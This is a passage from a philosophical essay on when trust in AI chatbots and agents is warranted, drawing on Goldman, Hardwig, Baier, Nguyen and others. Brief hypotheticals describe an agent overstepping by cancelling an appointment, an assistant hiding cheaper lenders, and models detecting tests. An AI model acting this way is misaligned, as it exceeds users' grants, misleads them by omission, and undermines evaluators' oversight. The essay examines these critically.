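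Hardwig (1991) describes trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001) replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons of her own for believing one expert over another. He lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Some of these are more useful than others for judging a chatbot.

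A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as a sign of expertise, though he warns that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than they are. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly to almost any objection, whether or not its answer is right, so how well it argues is a very weak sign of expertise. The user can still use the parts of its argument that she can check herself, such as a sum or a quotation from her own tenancy agreement, as evidence.

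Credentials also lose much of their value, because a chatbot can pass a law exam and then fail at a task that any human who passed would find easy. Independent testing is more useful, as long as it covers the user's kind of question and the version of the chatbot she is using.

Goldman illustrates how interests can matter with a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot has no career to protect, but its developer has products to sell and may want users to enjoy their conversations. Users can therefore still consider interests if they look at the company's, which matter more when the chatbot recommends a laptop than when it converts ounces to grams. Some people may overlook these interests if they doubt human advisers,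 although such doubts are not evidence that a company's chatbot is impartial. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), a small study of 55 Colombian students, found that those with less trust in peers, adults and priests were more likely to choose AI as a guide.

According to Goldman, track records may be a novice's best evidence about experts. A novice can check many past answers because they become easy to verify later. Only an expert can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Of the evidence novices use to judge experts, track records carry over best to AI, because testers can give a chatbot thousands of questions with known answers, which would be impractical with a doctor. Like any reliability figure, the result applies only to the tested version and to similar questions.

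### Why agreement between chatbots may add little

A user who can't check a chatbot's track record might ask several chatbots and go with the majority. If five chatbots each answer yes/no questions correctly 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single chatbot.

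Goldman explains this with a standard result from probability theory. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two advisers each asserting it. The strength of their combined support is

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction measures how much the second adviser's agreement adds. A guru's devoted follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction is 1 and the follower's agreement adds nothing. The same holds for a follower who agrees only 40 percent of the time, if that rate is the same for true and false claims.

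Most pairs of chatbots are probably somewhere between complete independence and complete copying. The table shows what happens with two advisers who are each right 80 percent of the time on yes/no questions.

| Errors | Second agrees when first is right | Second agrees when first is wrong | Questions they agree on | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 68% | 94% |
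| Partly shared | 90% | 60% | 84% | 86% |
| Identical | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The more often advisers agree, the less reassuring their agreement is. Disagreement is useful because it lowers the chance that the first adviser is right from 80 to 50 percent.

Chatbots can easily share errors because developers train them on overlapping data and for similar goals. Full Fact found several chatbots giving rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it, and a vote among those chatbots could have confirmed the mistake. Goldman also rejects the idea that a novice should assume independence until she learns otherwise, because people in the same field often share influences even when they don't copy each other.

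Coady (2006) objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general. Followers can be informative if they chose their leader well. If a bank tests six models and builds its assistant on one of them, its choice is some evidence that the model is good. But when the assistant and the original model agree about a mortgage rule, their agreement is hardly any evidence about the rule. A customer would learn more from a source that reached its answer by a different route, such as the regulator's page.

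### Depending on AI as an instrument

Hardwig's chain of experts has to end with someone who has the evidence. A chatbot's answer about a drug may go back to a pharmacologist's article, and a link to the article lets the user follow the chain. But nobody knows the reasons behind a screening program's score for a particular mammogram. The program's developers know how often such scores have been right, which is roughly what most people know, at best, about a thermometer.

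The philosopher Ernest Sosa argued in 2006 that learning from testimony is a form of learning from instruments. A driver relies on her satnav without knowing how it works. On this view, which is close to reliabilism, the satnav's actual reliability is enough to give her knowledge. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, reply that people have to make instruments reliable and keep them so by calibrating them, which means comparing them with other instruments and correcting the differences. Even standard time comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, none of which is perfect. If the clocks drift too far apart, scientists recalibrate them using theories about what might have caused the drift.

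Calibrating an instrument at a few points does not always make it accurate between them. Early thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees Celsius gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Two chatbots with the same benchmark score can differ similarly on everyday questions. But a chatbot is harder to test because its questions don't lie on a scale. A thermometer that is accurate at 40 and 42 degrees will be close to accurate at 41, but a chatbot that is right about notice periods in England and Wales may still be wrong about Scotland.

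An instrument also needs people to look after it. Miller and Freiman describe the common view that someone who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who designed, built and maintain it. The philosopher Philip Nickel adds institutions to these people, since users may have evidence that a failure would bring penalties and that others have staked their reputations on the technology. Hospital staff can ask when a technician last calibrated their blood-pressure monitors. To depend on a chatbot in the same way, a user would need evidence that someone had tested the current version on questions like hers and would correct it if it got worse.

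### Whether a chatbot can vouch for a claim

Testimony differs from an instrument's reading because the speaker vouches for what she says. When a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, the customer can ask for her reasons and hold her responsible if she is wrong.

The standard view among philosophers is that only people can testify. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated airport announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that passengers can reasonably believe them because they relay what somebody knows. This reasoning works for an airport, where staff know the departure times, but not always for a chatbot, which can produce an answer that nobody knows to be true.

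Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines can't testify because nobody can hold a machine responsible. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account, in which asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. On this account, a two-year-old who says the house is on fire without understanding that this means leaving hasn't really asserted it. Machines can't make assertions either, the paper argues, because they are not responsible agents. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

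Freiman and Miller take a middle position and call such output quasi-testimony. It can work like testimony under some conditions, but it comes from something without moral worth, and machines make different kinds of errors from people. Another difference they listed was that computers could not easily switch to contexts they had not been programmed for. Chatbots have since made that difference much less important. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) treats conversational AI as a challenge to theories of testimony built around humans.

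Part of the disagreement is about the word "assert". Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, proposes that chatbot output satisfies different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why both answers have some appeal. Schlangen (2025) shows that if assertion requires being a person, one could conclude that language models don't assert anything or, if one already believes they do, that they are persons. Schlangen concludes that they produce only "loose talk". *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a similar choice between denying that chatbots speak and broadening the notion of responsibility.

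Even if machines can't testify, their output can be a reason for belief. As Fricker points out, tree rings are excellent evidence of a tree's age, though they don't testify to it. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that somebody still has to take responsibility for reading the rings as evidence. With a chatbot, that person will often be the user. She then needs her own evidence that the chatbot is reliable on the kind of question she is asking. Since nobody has promised her anything, she should treat "I'm certain" as an instrument reading and compare it with the chatbot's record. If an airline agrees to honour whatever its assistant tells customers about refunds, customers can rely on the airline's promise.

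Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* that courts force machine output into existing categories, as hearsay, as physical evidence or as part of a human expert's method. None of these fully equips a jury to judge how credible the machine is. For a program, the nearest equivalent to cross-examining a witness about her eyesight is probably examining its test results and the conditions in which it ran.

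### Conditions for depending on AI agents

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026), combines parts of both models. It covers AI agents that seek or produce knowledge without continuous human input and so change what people and other agents read. The paper sets three conditions for depending on such an agent, which resemble what Hardwig required of a colleague.

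The agent must be demonstrably competent in its field, and remain so as facts change. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should also update related claims about the Catholic church's views. It must be falsifiable, meaning that it provides a record of its sources and reasoning that others can challenge, and states what would invalidate its conclusion. And it must reliably behave as an honest and careful person would by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its conclusions when the evidence changes. Marchal and colleagues don't require it to have any particular inner states.

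They also propose institutions to support these conditions. Agents would carry secure digital credentials with details such as their owner and model version, and signed records would show who or what had produced a piece of content. Agents would log their exchanges so another agent could settle disputes between them. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted material. The public would help decide how many errors are acceptable in fields such as medicine and law. Developers would publicly log significant updates and retract false outputs.

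Some of this would fix problems that users can't solve alone. A radiologist could learn from credentials that the program in her clinic is no longer the version from the trial. Records of origin could show that five reports of a company's collapse all come from one fictional post on social media, a danger that Marchal and colleagues describe. But a signature shows only where an answer came from, and the answer may still be false. An agent brought in to settle a dispute may also share the errors of the agents it is judging.

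The falsifiability condition is the hardest to meet. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning today's models write out may not reflect how they reached their answers, and that users may ignore long explanations or be reassured by them without good reason. Tracking who produced what also creates a risk of surveillance. The framework is a proposal, so there is no evidence yet that people would depend on AI more wisely under it.

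### Losing the skill to check

People can challenge an agent's reasoning only if they can follow it. Marchal and colleagues worry that relying on AI will weaken this ability, especially if agents solve problems before users have worked out what to ask. In the extreme case, humans would depend on AI in fields they no longer understood, and Hardwig's chain would no longer end with a person who had the evidence.

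There is little evidence so far on whether depending on AI makes people lose skills. Marchal and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, to support this worry, but note that a loss of skill may take years to appear. Habits can form much faster. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it more often afterwards than people who had worked alone. This shows that their choices changed, but not that they lost any ability.

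Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment provides some contrary evidence. People rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they had money at stake and immediate feedback. Many evidently could check the advice but hadn't bothered. But an experiment this short can't rule out a gradual decline, and it provides little evidence about students who have never learned to do a task without AI. AI could also help people practise. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask a user what she thinks of her essay's structure instead of offering to turn her notes into a finished essay.

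Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Hardwig believed that his car's carburettor needed rebuilding without having the evidence himself, and relying on a mechanic probably did him no harm. The loss matters more when the skill's replacement may get worse. The tenant in the earlier calculation gains £10 from a right answer and loses £10 from a wrong one. Finding the rule herself is worth £6, and an unchecked answer from a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time is worth £8. If she uses the chatbot for years and gets so out of practice that her own research is worth only £2, she loses nothing as long as the chatbot stays as good as it was.

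Then an update reduces its accuracy to 70 percent, and an unchecked answer is worth £4. With her old skill she would have gone back to finding the rule herself and earned £6. Now the chatbot is her best option even though it is worse than before. Her reliance is reasonable at every step, but she ends up £2 worse off per question and may not notice that the answers have got worse.

A hospital could check for this kind of loss by having its radiologists read a sample of scans without the program each year and comparing the results with earlier years. This would also give them some practice, though it would take up a little of the time the program saves.

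## Whether trust in AI requires more than reliability

A hospital can measure how often its screening software and its radiologists are right. But a patient may also want her radiologist to care about her health, or at least to take his duty to her seriously. Many philosophers think that trusting someone means expecting this kind of concern or sense of duty from them, and some conclude that nobody can trust a machine.

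### Betrayal and disappointment

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had only relied on his habits. According to Baier, people who trust someone rely on that person's goodwill towards them. They accept that the person could harm them but don't expect it.

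People can still rely on others they no longer trust. If someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may still have to shop there. They can rely on the shopkeeper to check his shelves because he wants to protect his profits, even if they no longer think he cares about them.

Trusting someone also means giving them some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. Similarly, an AI agent asked to book a flight could overstep by also cancelling a dentist's appointment that clashed with the flight.

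However, trust may not require goodwill. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor for his professionalism without expecting goodwill from him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reviews two later accounts that don't require it. For Richard Holton, trusting someone means relying on her while taking the "participant stance", which is to treat her as a person responsible for what she does and to be ready to feel betrayed if she fails. Katherine Hawley objected that people can take this stance without trusting. Her partner might rely on her to cook every night and treat her as a responsible person, but she has never agreed to cook, so he would have no reason to feel betrayed if she didn't.

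On Hawley's account, people trust someone when they think she is committed to doing something and count on her to do it. The commitment can be unspoken, and the motive for keeping it doesn't matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Hawley's example of a colleague who reliably brings too much lunch to work. Others may come to rely on the leftovers, but the colleague has made no commitment to feed them.

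### The argument that nobody can trust AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, and Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, use this distinction to argue that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Their arguments have roughly the same structure:

1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on her, is to expect her to act out of goodwill or because she ought to.
2. Only a being with feelings or motives of its own can have goodwill, and only one that people can hold responsible can have obligations.
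3. AI systems have no such feelings or motives, and nobody can sensibly blame them.
4. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Hatherley compares a thief who relies on a homeowner to leave for work at nine with a man in pain who visits his doctor of 15 years. Both rely on someone, but only the patient trusts the person he relies on. A person who "trusts" an AI system is more like the thief, or someone confident that the sun will rise. Hatherley would therefore prefer policymakers to say "reliable AI" rather than "trustworthy AI".

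Ryan adds a practical reason to avoid the word "trust" for AI. If an AI system could deserve trust, its makers might blame it when it caused harm. Ryan wants responsibility to stay with the people and companies that build and use it. On this view, eBay's customers rely on its website to work and trust the company to deal with fraud.

Ryan was writing about narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks. Today's chatbots handle far more kinds of tasks, but that alone doesn't give them goodwill or make them appropriate targets of blame, so the argument applies to them about as well as it did to older systems.

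The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Psychologists who measure trust usually mean a willingness to count on something when the outcome is uncertain, and people can clearly have that attitude to a chatbot. Ryan discusses a similar "rational" account of trust and classifies it as reliance. To that extent, the dispute is about what to call the attitude, and no survey result depends on it. But Ryan and Hatherley also ask what people lose when they depend on something that has no stake in their welfare, and changing the word doesn't answer that question.

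### Trusting a rope

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people trust objects in a sense stronger than reliance. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped thinking about whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but keeps testing it, so he doesn't trust it. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, also holds that people really trust inanimate objects.

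Nguyen accepts Baier's test of betrayal and thinks that trust in objects can meet it. People speak of their own hands or memory betraying them. They feel something similar when a rope fails, because they had made it part of how they act. Nguyen doesn't claim that the rope is to blame, and presents trust in objects as one form of trust alongside trust between people.

Nguyen argues that a climber trusts the rope itself, not only its manufacturer, because the manufacturer's good intentions don't guarantee that an old rope is still safe after years of falls. Machine learning is another example, since even the makers don't fully understand what they have built.

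This account describes daily use of chatbots fairly well. A woman who checks every answer relies on the chatbot without trusting it, as the man relies on the muddy field. She would start to trust it when she stopped thinking of checking. But the account covers only what trust is. A person can have an unquestioning attitude to a rotten ladder, so we need something else to determine when the attitude is a good one.

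### Trustworthiness as doing a job properly

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) try to supply a standard of trustworthiness that does not require goodwill. On their account, a system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function.

An artefact can get a function from what its designer intends it to do, or from something useful that things of its kind did in the past, which helps explain why people still make them. A knife gets its function of cutting from both. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the history. Suppose a designer builds a cancer-detection program that cannot recognise even the simplest tumours. It works exactly as designed, but it isn't trustworthy, because cancer-detection programs continue to exist thanks to the tumours they find.

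The account also explains why lists of requirements for trustworthy AI should vary from system to system. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system should be explainable, because people need to know how to improve their scores, but a diagnostic program may not need to be, because most patients would understand little of the explanation.

However, a system can fulfil its function and still work against its user. Suppose a video app survives because it keeps people watching, which earns its owner money. If it keeps a user watching at two in the morning, it meets its functional obligations, but a user who wants to sleep has good reason not to trust it. Simion and Kelp could reply that the app is trustworthy only at holding attention, since they let the interests of the people making the judgment help determine which tasks count. The user would then need to know what the app is really for.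 *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a response to their paper, builds this concern into the definition by requiring both that the technology be reliable and that the people and institutions involved with it be trustworthy.

### Trust that a contract will hold

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in an AI system as trust that it will keep a particular contract, whether written or understood. The user must be vulnerable to what the system does and able to anticipate its effects. One contract might be that a chatbot's tax answers match the current rules, and another that it keeps the user's income private. The chatbot could keep the first and break the second, so "I trust this chatbot" is incomplete unless the user says what she trusts it to do.

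On this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose two people each expect a tax chatbot to be right 95 times in 100, and it is. One expects this because she has read an independent test, and the other because he likes the chatbot's friendly voice. Their expectations are equally accurate, but only her trust is warranted. If an update reduces the chatbot's accuracy to 70 percent and the testers report it, her trust will fall, but his will stay the same because the voice hasn't changed.

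Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by making a system more or less trustworthy and seeing whether people's trust changes accordingly. According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust can become warranted when a user follows the system's reasoning and finds it sound, or when she observes its behaviour. With an opaque network, she mostly has to rely on its behaviour or someone else's report of it.

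The contract account gives a usable standard for judging the attitude that surveys and questionnaires measure, and it shows that expected accuracy can match actual accuracy by luck. It doesn't refute Ryan and Hatherley, who could call everything it describes warranted reliance.

### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate covers only what the testers chose to measure. Suppose a mortgage assistant makes only true statements but never mentions lenders that don't pay its owner a commission. It would score 100 percent on a test of factual accuracy, but a customer who missed a loan £30 a month cheaper would pay an extra £9,000 over 25 years. Testers could catch this by counting how often the assistant names the cheapest loan, but only if they thought of doing so. Marchal and colleagues make the related demand that AI agents be both competent and aligned with people's own goals in seeking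 knowledge.

A record may also depend on incentives that can change. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female employees well only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him as long as the law stays in force, but years of good behaviour are poor evidence of what he would do if it were repealed.

People's goodwill is useful partly because it gives others a reason to expect decent behaviour in new situations. A user who can't count on a machine's goodwill needs another reason to expect its record to hold in new conditions. If testers have only watched an AI purchasing agent handle £20 orders, they have little evidence of how it will negotiate a £20,000 one. They can simulate larger orders, but some models can detect that it is a test. The owner's incentives can also change, as when a travel company starts selling the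 top place in its assistant's answers.

How reliable a system needs to be also depends on who will answer for its mistakes, which the record doesn't show. The tenant in the earlier example needed a chatbot that was right 96 percent of the time before using it unchecked, because a wrong answer would cost her £90. If the company that owns the chatbot promised to refund £80 of any loss, a mistake would cost her only £10, and the threshold would fall to 80 percent. The promise would move most of the cost to the company and give it a reason to find the errors, but it wouldn't make the chatbot more accurate or reduce the total damage.

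### When distrust of a company is evidence

Nearly half of Americans have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. This may be a good reason to doubt the companies' products, depending on what the distrust is about and who tested the products.

For Hawley, distrusting someone means thinking that they have a commitment but not relying on them to keep it. This doesn't require believing that they have ill will, because people also distrust the careless. The reason for distrust affects how to interpret a company's test results. If the company is careless, its figures could be too high or too low, but if it wants to impress investors, they will tend to be too high.

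Suppose a reader thinks a new system has a 50 percent chance of meeting a safety standard. If it does meet the standard, its maker would announce a pass 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't, a scrupulous company would still announce a pass 10 percent of the time, by mistake, and an unscrupulous company would announce one 60 percent of the time. An announcement from the scrupulous company should raise the reader's estimate to 90 percent, but one from the unscrupulous company should raise it only to 60 percent. So distrust of a company is a reason to give its announcement less weight, but not a reason to treat a good result as evidence that the system is bad.

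Companies can also mislead without inventing results. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and its developer runs ten tests of 100 questions each and publishes only the best result. The published figure will be about 94 percent on average. With 1,000 questions in each test, it will be a little over 91 percent. A reader who suspects this selection should discount small tests more than large ones. The reader should discount the result even more if the ten tests covered different subjects and the company published only the easiest.

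The company's honesty matters much less when outsiders choose the questions, keep them secret and mark the answers. A proof that several independent checkers accept is about equally convincing whoever publishes it. The sources of distrust listed in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* include designers whose interests differ from those of the people their tools affect, and the lack of a known correct answer to compare some results with. Distrust of the company matters most when both are present, because nobody else can then check its figures.

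Even a perfect independent test of a chatbot covers only the current version. The company decides whether to replace that version later, whether to tell anyone, and what to do with the data it collects. Someone who distrusts the company may reasonably accept that its chatbot is accurate today and still refuse to build a business around it. But disliking a chief executive's politics is no reason to doubt an independent measurement of how often the company's chatbot answers tax questions correctly.

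### Well-placed trust

Governments and companies often want people to trust AI more, arguing that people won't use systems they distrust. O'Neill's work on trust suggests that more trust is good only where it goes to those who deserve it. In a passage Ryan quotes, she observes that deceivers can attract trust and that trustworthy people can fail to get it. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* similarly sorts cases in which people's trust or mistrust doesn't match a medical system's trustworthiness.

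Suppose one chatbot is right 97 percent of the time and another 70 percent, and a mistake costs £10. For the tenant, an unchecked answer from the first chatbot is worth £3.40 more than finding the rule herself, and an unchecked answer from the second is worth £2 less than finding it herself. If a campaign persuaded 100 tenants to use the first chatbot once and another 100 to use the second once, the first group would gain £340 and the second would lose £200. Telling all the tenants which chatbot was more reliable would secure the gain without the loss.

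Most people can't judge which AI systems deserve trust. Nguyen argues that limited beings can't question everything and often have to take an unquestioning attitude to cope. This attitude can be well placed even if people don't investigate every tool themselves, which nobody would have time to do. A climber, for example, can put the rope out of her mind because someone inspected it that morning. Similarly, people who can't inspect a chatbot need testers who can, and a way to tell which testers are independent.

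Trusting people sometimes helps make them more trustworthy. Parents may lend their teenager the car in the hope that he will become more responsible. This may be a reason to trust people slightly more than the evidence supports, but it doesn't apply to AI. A chatbot doesn't become more accurate when its user stops checking its answers, and its developer may become less careful.

### Whether trust is the wrong aim

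Benk and Sokol, who gave the example of the hiker who took the shorter path and was hurt in the storm, have a deeper objection to making trust the aim. They distinguish small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from large-world problems, in which some of them are unknown or unknowable. Checking a notice period is a small-world problem, while deciding whether to change career is a large-world one, and the person deciding may not know what she wants until she has thought about it for months.

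An AI system can also change the standard people use to judge whether its advice is correct, and calibrated trust depends on that standard. If a chatbot persuades someone considering a career change to care more about money, its advice to join a bank may then look better to her than it would have before.

Benk and Sokol also point out that following advice is only one way of dealing with uncertainty. People also adopt rules, move in small steps or wait for more information, and the hiker could have turned back. If an interface offers her one recommendation to accept or reject, its designers have already decided what the question is. Benk and Sokol therefore think a focus on trust hinders alignment between people and AI. They would like people and AI to work out together what the goals and options are, and what remains uncertain.

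They consider the reply that trust calibration only needs better mathematics, such as the decision-theoretic framework of Guo and colleagues. They answer that the framework requires known values for each outcome and an optimal benchmark, so it applies only once someone has settled the problem. That seems right for the career decision.

A better reply is that the question of trust arises again with each kind of help the system gives. If the hiker asks an AI system what she should consider before choosing a path, she is counting on it to mention shelter. If it helps her clarify her goals, she is counting on it not to steer her towards someone else's. These are also contracts in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, and testers can check some of them. For example, they could ask experienced hikers what matters in a storm and count how often the system leaves out something important.

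Nobody can write a test for what a person ought to want. Benk and Sokol accept that trust matters but object to using it as a general-purpose aim. Their objection is strongest for decisions like changing careers, where a system could pass every available test and still leave someone with a life she wouldn't have chosen.
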